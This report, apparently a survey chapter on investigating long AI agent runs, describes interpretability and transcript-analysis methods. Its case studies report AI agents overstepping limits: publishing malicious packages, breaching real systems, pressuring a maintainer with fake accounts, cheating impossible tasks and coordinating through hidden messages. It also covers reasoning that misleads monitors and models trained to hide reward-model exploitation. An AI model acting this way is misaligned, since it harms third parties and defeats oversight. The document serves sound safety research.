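The first two results are useful because they identify a cluster that protects against the bad advice and another, triggered by the word "ridiculous", that promotes it. But the last two labels are misleading. Switching off the "safety deflection" cluster eliminated harmful answers, though its label suggests they would increase. Switching off the "unsafe" cluster doubled harmful answers. One possible reason is that the graphs explained only the first token of the reply, while the harm usually comes later. The same problem could arise with an agent if a graph covers only the first token of a long action.

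*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tests features on new text before naming them. A language model proposes concepts from the original prompt, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", and a person approves the list. For each concept, the method writes a short probe such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and records where each feature is most active. It names a feature "Texas" if the feature consistently peaks on that word, and "say Austin" if it peaks on a word such as "is" just before "Austin".

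On five short factual prompts, the features selected this way had an average replacement score of 0.54 and a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs. These scores depend on which features the method keeps and very little on how it groups or names them, so they are not evidence that the labels are right. The probes also have to suit the text. English probes produced no usable groups for a French version of one prompt, and a similar mismatch could occur with logs or code.

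### Searching a long transcript

Long runs exceed an assistant's context limit, and models overlook details in very long inputs, so an assistant can't reliably find the step where a run went wrong by reading the whole transcript. *SAFARI*, a system presented at ICML in 2026, gives the assistant tools to search the transcript and read selected segments, along with a short memory that persists between readings. In the invoicing run, such an assistant could search for the name of the test file, read the steps around the edit, note the question of whether anyone had forbidden changes to tests, and then search for the answer.

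SAFARI beat earlier methods by 20% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, and by 19% on part of another benchmark, TRAIL, where it had a budget of only 25,000 tokens. Its precision was 0.58 when the fault lay five times further into the transcript than the model's context could reach. That is far better than a method that can't read that part could do, but about four in ten of the faults SAFARI reported would be wrong.

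Results on Who&When may be too optimistic for long runs, because its runs average only 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In each run, people marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. In half the runs, at least 48 more steps followed the marked step. In one travel-planning run, an agent mistook a nightly price for the cost of two nights. Later checks corrected a different error in the budget but not this one.

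Zhang and colleagues tested six methods with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reading the whole log at once found the exact step containing the error in 7.6% of runs, and the best existing method found it in 13.2%. Repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error found it in only 3.4%. Halving is much more reliable when resampling gives a measured probability at each midpoint than when a model has to guess from the text.

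The paper's own method reached 24.1% accuracy, or 37.4% when an answer within five steps counted as correct. It summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, and reads the original text of those steps. It then checks whether the error was already present in the instructions the agent was following. A stronger model might do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the question itself. Two people annotating the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs differed by more than 20 steps. An investigator should therefore use an assistant's answer to decide where to start resampling, with a wide margin around it.

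Extra searching is useful mainly on long runs. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps testing rival explanations and discards those that new evidence contradicts. This helped on the two benchmarks with the longest logs. On shorter runs, the assistant's first answer had already covered most of the evidence.

### Labelling a run on a timeline

Besides looking for faults, a reviewer may read a transcript to see how a whole run unfolded. Pilditch and colleagues built a tool, Transect, that helps with this. One set of scanners extracts recorded facts, such as context compactions, messages from human operators and token counts, without using a model. Another set uses language models to classify what the agent was doing into categories the analyst defined beforehand. Transect places all the results on one timeline, where the reviewer can click on any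 label to read the original turn.

In the machine-learning research project described earlier, the timeline showed that the agent spent a long opening period setting up its tools, and the operator often had to help with permissions. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses, and 56 as reflecting. Because each output got only one label, Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the activity was absent.

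Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of outputs. This measures consistency, not accuracy, since an unclear definition can produce the same wrong label five times. The agent was also built on Claude Opus 4.7, so the judge may have been prone to the same errors. Transect supports using several models as judges, which would reduce that risk.

A timeline also makes coincidences easy to notice. A new phase of work began within ten steps of four of the eight compactions. This doesn't show that compaction changed the agent's direction, because the run had 129 phases and a new one began every four or five outputs on average. Many randomly chosen points would also have a new phase soon after them.

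### Running a whole investigation

An auditing agent chooses its own questions and experiments. Anthropic tested early versions in 2025 on a model with a hidden motive, which three out of four human teams had found. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigating agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis and succeeded only 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

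Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same puzzle to test whether NLAs, which describe activations in words, help such an agent. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

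The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original puzzle. Depending on the experiment, it could talk to the target, read the target's activations with an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, and search the target's training data. The auditor succeeded if its report showed that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it had the chocolate habit.

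Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found that the NLA's descriptions of activations from the reply mentioned known reward-model biases.

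Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits. In the earlier work, they helped only when their own training data included the invented documents. In the new test, the researchers trained both tools on generic data.

The NLA result depends on some favourable choices. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer described individual biases but not the general concept. An investigator facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. This was reasonable, but it could favour the tool they were testing.

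Searching the training data sometimes worked better than reading activations. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and an NLA gave no further benefit. With access to all the training data, it did worse because it assumed the problem came from later training and looked mostly there. The same tendency to settle on an early hypothesis limited the 2025 agents.

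Success rates of this size make repeated runs worthwhile. If each run succeeds 13% of the time and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone still has to tell which reports are correct. The test also concerned a lasting motive that showed up in short conversations, so it is weak evidence of how well an auditing agent would explain one action late in a long run.

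### Checking an assistant's conclusions

An assistant that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the agent's own justification. If the agent in the invoicing run writes that the expected total is out of date, the assistant might label the edit to the test as a legitimate correction. A run by Claude Mythos 5 misled the automated monitors that reviewed it. As a safeguard, a second assistant can label the same steps from the tool calls and results alone, and a person can then read the steps where their labels differ.

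The wording of a judge's instructions can also decide the result, as when a small change to the answer format removed a judge's preference for turn-averaged features. Investigators should try several wordings and report how much the result varies. Comparing the judge with people also helps, but high overall agreement can hide errors on rare labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grader to look for signs that a model suspected a test, and it agreed with hand grading on 97% of 186 descriptions. If only 3% of descriptions in another collection showed such signs, a grader that never flagged anything would also be right 97% of the time. Investigators should therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately.

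Analysts can also influence the outcome, often without meaning to. Four possible judge models, three sets of categories and three ways to divide up the run make 36 possible analyses, and an analyst may be able to find one that supports almost any theory. Default settings can matter just as much. If the user doesn't say which attempts at a task to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one, which would be a poor choice for studying failures. Analysts can reduce this freedom by choosing the categories and settings on a practice run and recording them before they open the run they want to study. Transect also helps users test whether renaming the categories without changing their definitions changes the labels.

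In blind relabelling, a person labels a random sample of steps without seeing the assistant's labels or knowing the current theory. If the person and the assistant agree on 90 of 100 steps, the true rate of agreement is probably between 84% and 96%. Rare labels need their own sample. In the research project, only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses, and a random sample of 100 outputs would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them.

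**Planted answers and matched controls.** The investigator tests the assistant by giving it some runs with a known cause and similar runs without that cause. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods this way. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and did not flag two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so this was a fairly easy test.

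The controls matter as much as the planted cases. Suppose an assistant finds the planted cause in eight of ten runs but reports the same cause in six of ten controls. If the cause had a 50% chance of being present beforehand, the assistant's report raises that only to 57%.

The assistant must predict the result of an intervention before anyone runs it. For example, it might predict that deleting the comment in the tax file will lower the share of test edits from 70% to below 40%. The investigator then reruns the agent with and without the comment. The misleading labels in the medical example would have failed a test like this. The assistant should not be allowed to revise its prediction afterwards or choose which reruns count.

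### How much human time remains

In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers and engineers described how they review the work of agents that run for a few minutes to more than 19 hours. Nine said that making sense of one run took at least an hour, and none gave a figure below 30 minutes. They were trying to understand research results, not activations, so a causal investigation would take longer.

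Asking the agent for a summary solves only part of the problem, because people have to know what to ask about. One study participant discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Suh and colleagues built a workspace that shows the run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, along with its stated reasons. In a study with 14 researchers, participants rated the agent's decisions as clearer and the work as less demanding than with an ordinary chat interface. Those ratings don't show that participants understood the run more accurately, and the agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

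Automation can also reduce reading time by discarding most of the material. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a model rate them, and reviewed only the top ten by hand, of which two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active although the text so far mentioned only a city and a highway that began to follow "the North". The model being studied went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". We can't tell from this review how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting. Reading a random sample of them would give an estimate, but would take up some of the time saved.

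A rough budget for one long run might include two hours of a person's time on the timeline and the original turns behind it. Relabelling 100 steps at a minute each would take another hour and 40 minutes, as would checking five automatically annotated graphs at 20 minutes each. The total is a little over five hours, not counting the time to design interventions and interpret their results. Annotating the five graphs by hand would take five to ten hours on its own.

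## A worked investigation: one agent run of 1,881 actions

In 2026 Anthropic applied many of these methods to one run by Claude Mythos 5. The run was a capture-the-flag challenge, a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet accessible. The model found the connection, published a malicious software package online and got into a real company's database. In its written reasoning, it mostly described this internet as a simulation.

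In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded from that reasoning that the model had believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this conclusion because it had been based only on the model's statements about its beliefs.

### Finding the run

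The search began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. This first search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August and found a fourth incident among them, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

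It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of sub-agents. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but an AI reviewer can miss a case if the agent's reasoning is persuasive. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When it saw only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, because in another of the incidents the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the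 model had not written about the harm it caused.

### Reading the record

The model reached the real internet at action 30. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to publish the package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the session trying to register an account and published the package at around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The session timed out at action 1,881, while the model was preparing another package. The context was compacted at about actions 870 and 1,690.

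Early in its reasoning, the model considered whether the internet it was using was real. At action 81, it remarked that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and not acceptable, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. One reason was that it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identity, though they were genuine. Another was that the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

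The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real or simulated, although this passage alone looks like an honest mistake. In five places, it responded to signs of a real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so they show a lack of interest in the question more than a willingness to do harm.

### Judging the same evidence without the context

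Anthropic next tested whether the model could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 one tool output each from the run, without the preceding context, and had them classify it as evidence of a real or a simulated system. They classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system.

In the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated an output as real in three cases, which Anthropic reports as about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether it was real in 27%. Three cases are less than 0.2% of 1,881 actions, so the percentages probably refer to a subset of around 270.

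The gap shows that the context changed how the model interpreted the evidence, though some of that change could be reasonable. The prompt had told the model it had no internet access, which the separate copies didn't know. Suppose this statement justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output was twice as likely if the internet was real as if it was simulated. Ten independent outputs would multiply the odds of a real internet by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise its probability to about 91%. The prompt can therefore justify dismissing the first few signs of a real internet, but not hundreds of them. This calculation assumes the outputs are independent, which they may not be, because a good enough replica of the internet would produce all the same outputs.

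### Asking the model as the run went on

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged a possible real-world impact changed greatly over the run.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after deciding to publish (about action 70) | about 88% |
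| Up to about action 170 | about 60% |
| By action 250 | about 15% |
| From there to the first compaction | 5% to 25% |
| Between the two compactions, including publication | near 0% |
| After the second compaction | about 40%, then about 30% |

The peak came just after the model committed to its plan. Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model knowingly took actions that might cause harm. But the question itself may have contributed to the peak, since it raised an issue the model might not have been considering.

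The evidence about the internet had not changed, so the jump after the second compaction must have come from what the summary kept or left out. An investigator could test this by restoring passages from the old context to the summary, a few at a time, and repeating the question. Anthropic has published the transcript with light redactions, so outsiders can also look for passages that might explain the change.

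The answers also depended on when and how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers right after a dangerous action and in 17% after other actions. When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic considers both effects small. The second effect is more worrying because it suggests that the model admits less when it expects people to read the answer.

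When the model admitted a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. For example, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. But the model may have had no settled belief and produced a new estimate each time someone asked.

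### Editing the evidence and the instructions

Questions can reveal only the model's stated belief. To test whether that belief affected its actions, the researchers resampled the run from action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the text before each point to make the internet look either more real or more simulated, for instance by adding genuine or fake certificate details. They then let the model continue for five turns, with another Claude model simulating the tool results.

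At action 67, when the model saw evidence of a real internet, it said its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the action in about 45% of continuations either way. At action 58, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations, whichever evidence it saw.

If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, this much doubt should have made it act less often. A stronger edit did change its behaviour. When the researchers added one line to a tool output stating that a host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Both results are consistent with a model that carries on unless it is certain of harm, which is why Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless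 as well as biased.

Another experiment tested whether the model continued mainly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took before the action under study.

| Model turns since the reminder | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
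| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The model's own activity seems to weaken the instruction, but the numbers alone don't show whether the cause is the activity or only the distance. Inserting three turns of unrelated work after the reminder would show which it is.

All these experiments kept the earlier part of the run, in which the model had already begun to overstep. Anthropic notes that this could encourage further bad behaviour. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the outputs, and it trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute rates.

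### What the activations added

The evidence so far suggested that the model's stated confidence was unjustified, but it didn't show whether the model internally represented doubt about what it wrote. The researchers looked for such doubt with the template lens, which scores single words, and with NLAs.

The template lens registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences, although the model had written no such hedges. The model could have been unsure whether the environment was simulated, or unsure of something else, such as whether its next command would work.

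The NLA results seem more direct. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, but for 44 of them (19%), NLA descriptions indicated that it was real. The researchers counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't raise the question of whether anything was real, so that the NLA could not simply repeat that text. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout page, while the NLA description referred to a real Stripe page that had loaded.

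This has innocent explanations too. "Real" may mean only that the page worked and looked like Stripe's. An NLA is also first trained to imitate another model's guesses about a text, and a model given only this tool output would probably describe the page as real, as the separate copies of Mythos 5 did with most outputs. False alarms could produce a similar figure, since 20 readings per action, each with a 1% error rate, would flag about 18% of actions. Repeating the measurement on runs where the internet really was simulated would give a comparison rate.

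Finally, the researchers applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which the model had described its environment as simulated and its actions as harmless. They looked for descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". They counted an answer only if at least three of five repeated readings each contained ten or more tokens with such signals, which left 103 answers (4%). This rule filters out random variation between readings, but not a mistake that an NLA makes every time.

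Anthropic gives a benign reading of these 103 answers. In each one, the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards. "Building a justification for continuing" could therefore accurately describe the text even if the model had no hidden motive.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and only "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. NLA outputs can include false details, and single words from the template lens are hard to interpret. Anthropic gives more weight to the written reasoning and the follow-up answers because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It finds it notable that the internal readings agree with the follow-up answers, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The conclusion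 that the model reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly does not depend on the activations.

### Two other runs in the same assessment

An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, gave more serious thought to whether its internet was real. After its assigned target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing the internet it could reach and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped at action 1,238 when it recognised that the company was real.

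In July, Anthropic had cited this stop as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. Resampling made it look more like luck. When restarted from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. That figure would be much lower if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, and Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

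The recognition did matter, however. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. In this run, unlike the Mythos 5 run, what the model wrote about whether its situation was real strongly affected what it did.

The NLA evidence was also more specific in this run. It showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real but was still constructing reasons to carry on. Neither internal tool found hidden doubts elsewhere in the model's reasoning. A signal at one step is more useful than a slightly raised rate across a whole run, because an investigator can follow it up with edits at that step.

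The researchers also asked this model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on anyway in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated. NLAs gave a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210. As a control, the researchers examined answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. The Mythos 5 analysis had no such control, but this one may have been small. If it consisted of the other 15 answers to this question, it would show no signals about half the time even if they were as common there as in the 210.

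The researchers could explain much of the third case from text alone, without reading any activations. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it had reached a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and assumed that the exercise included the company. In resampling, it engaged with the company's site in about 69% of continuations. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old left the rate at 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and an explicit note in the user's message lowered it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission.

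### Looking for the origin in training

When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English speakers in Russian, faulty training examples confirmed what the NLA had suggested. Anthropic looked for similar confirmation here but found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model correctly said that its environment was simulated and used this to justify reckless or dishonest acts. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

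Anthropic found a change in training that probably made the problem worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. In a later experiment, it resumed training from an intermediate checkpoint with a larger set of such exercises. Biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10, averaged about 2.8 in the resulting model and about 4.1 in the released one. This is good evidence that training affects the general tendency, but it doesn't explain the decision at action 67.

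### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 also overstepped in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

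Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, analysed that run for AISI by changing and reading text rather than activations. At the point just before the model submitted its code, they compacted the transcript into a summary and edited it to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results or asked it about the maintainer.

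After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 30%).

These results agree with Anthropic's finding that a model's statements can change while its behaviour doesn't. But they seem to conflict with its finding that one clear line about a real host stopped the original upload, perhaps because the text was in a different position. Anthropic put its line in the most recent tool output and watched the next few turns, whereas AISI's edits were in a summary that moved further back in the context as the model worked. The scope reminders lost much of their effect within three turns.

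AISI's investigation also identified bad inferences without examining the model's internals. For instance, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. They counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would sometimes have favoured the opposite view, so this is strong evidence of bias, although it can't show whether the model had unstated doubts.

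Activations might be more useful for explaining why newer models do better. In simulated versions of the exercise, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs by Mythos 5, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 improved further partly because it is more aware that it may be under evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the progress comes from better training. Researchers could weaken the models' internal representation of being tested and see whether the harmful actions return, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards and away from that awareness.

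### What a circuit trace could have tested

In its methods section, Anthropic lists NLAs as its primary internal tool, together with the template lens. Attribution graphs are not among its methods. A graph could have tested whether the apparent doubts influenced what the model did next, which the other two tools can't do.

Two tokens would be worth tracing. One is in action 82, where the model settled on "simulated" but could have written "real". The other is in action 67, where it committed to publishing the package. The main accounts of the model's behaviour predict different results from these traces.

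| Account | Expected in the graphs | Expected from suppressing features |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted because it took the internet to be simulated | "Simulated" features contribute to the decision to publish | Suppressing them makes publishing less common |
| The model didn't care whether the internet was real | Neither "simulated" nor "real" features contribute much to the decision | Suppressing either changes little |
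| The wish to continue shaped the stated belief | Features for completing the task contribute to both the decision and the word "simulated" | Suppressing them makes both less common |

Anthropic's edits at action 67 already provide two suitable contexts, one with the evidence of a real internet and one without. A graph for each could show why the evidence changed the model's statements but not its actions. The "real" features might affect only the statements, or they might also inhibit publishing, but too weakly to outweigh the features for completing the task. If they do inhibit publishing, strengthening them should eventually stop the upload, as the unambiguous line did.

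To study why the scope reminder fades, researchers would need the extended graphs that cover attention. They could compare how strongly the heads that influence the next action attend to the reminder right after it appears and three turns later. If attention falls, the model is losing track of the instruction, but if it stays the same, something the model has written since then is probably outweighing the reminder.

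By action 67, the context contains many tool results, so the researchers would have to shorten it first. The shortened context should still lead to publication about 45% of the time, and adding the evidence of a real internet should still raise the share of statements that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The researchers would also need a dictionary for Mythos 5 with suitable features. The model wrote about simulations constantly, so a feature that tracks the topic of simulation would be active whatever the model believed. The researchers could test for this by checking whether a "simulated" feature is equally active when the model writes that the internet is not simulated.

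## Deciding how deep to look: circuits, cheaper internal readings, or the transcript alone

Anthropic based its main conclusions about the Mythos 5 run on text, and its readings of the model's activations added only weak support. Researchers disagree about whether text is usually enough. That depends partly on whether investigators need to know that an event happened, what the model represented at the time, or what caused it.

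### What a transcript can settle

Only someone who can run the same model can read its activations, but every agent run leaves a transcript, and many faults are visible in the text. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model read agent runs from two benchmarks and mark which rules of good conduct each run broke, such as using tools correctly or keeping track of the task's state. The language model saw the actions, tool results and intermediate state, but not whether the run succeeded.

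The judge found that losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this fault had a 49% lower probability of success. These are correlations, and a hard task could both confuse an agent and make it fail.

The study compared these judgements with SHAP and LIME, two standard methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction. On an ordinary classification task, their rankings were stable. On agent runs, the two methods could show which kinds of fault tended to accompany failure, but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a given run. This favours transcripts over SHAP- or LIME-style scoring, but it is not evidence for or against circuit tracing, because Chaduvula and colleagues did not study model internals.

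Working from text was much harder in the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the METR and Redwood team had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

From this they reconstructed most of what happened. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, an estimated 30% to 40% of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given the impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. They wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. About 700 of them eventually attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.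 The impossible exercises, the messages in the shared store and the false belief about the scorer are all visible in text.

Agents also wrote openly in their chain of thought that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. They did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even when they faked tool calls. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the preparations for such a fake remained visible. In a passage Henry quotes, OpenAI says its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running on these agents, so this is the company's estimate of how its own product would have performed.

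Reading text on this scale is expensive. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of API credits, or about $300 per transcript, and their AI assistants produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say the assistants were often unreliable. They tended to adopt the perspective of the agent they were reading about, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators could check only a small part of the assistants' work by hand.

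The transcripts also did not show why the agents were so ready to help one another. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation's scope did not include following this up. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since set out what a fuller inquiry would need, including running the models to reproduce the behaviour and searching the training data for similar incidents. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

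Without access to the main model, the investigators could neither resample from it nor read its activations, so the investigation didn't compare text-based methods with methods that use the model's internals.

### DeepMind's preference for simple methods

Behavioural evidence can also mislead without anyone tampering with it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, uses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

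Looking inside the model changed the result, but a single steering direction was enough. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's new approach, Nanda (2025) points out that simple steering worked better in this case than more complex methods.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues generalise this into a rule they call method minimalism. They recommend choosing a measurable task that tracks the real goal, then trying prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and using complicated methods only once these have failed.

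The rule comes partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it spent much of its time improving them, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, but it was unclear what a better score meant. The team learned more by testing predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda, Engels and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

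For agent runs, a suitable measurable task is predicting which edits to the context would change an action. Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test and found that internal readings gave no advantage over the transcript. An investigator who follows DeepMind's rule would therefore start with the transcript and reruns, then read activations if two explanations still fit the evidence.

It is hard to notice when a simple method has failed. Anthropic's tests apparently returned a perfect score, which a less suspicious team might have accepted. When a wrong result would have serious consequences, it makes sense to run one internal check even if the behavioural evidence looks conclusive.

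### Anthropic's concern about reasoning that models don't write down

Another reason Anthropic reads activations is that text may become less informative. Lindsey gives this as one reason for the change of priorities that the interpretability team announced in December 2026. The update cites Claude Mythos 5.2's improved ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

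In the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents' frankness is good evidence about those two models in July 2026, but investigators can't count on the same frankness from their successors.

Long runs may be less affected than short problems. Only text survives context compaction, so an agent has to write down any plan it will need afterward. The text will therefore probably keep showing what the agent planned, even if it shows less of why. For example, the note "update the test to 107" records the planned change but not whether the agent believed the old total was wrong.

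The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't verbalise and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, rather than trying to decompose models completely. It also continues basic research on model cognition and generalisation, some of it at levels of description above individual components. One aim is to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, which can't be done by explaining a single run.

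Anthropic and DeepMind would give an investigator similar practical advice, since neither requires a complete account of the network before using internal evidence.

### Relying on a reading without knowing the mechanism

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that this approach gives up too much understanding, because measuring interpretability against less demanding methods rewards whatever improves a score. Its example is natural language autoencoders. Users can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model writing the description can invent the thoughts they are trying to monitor.

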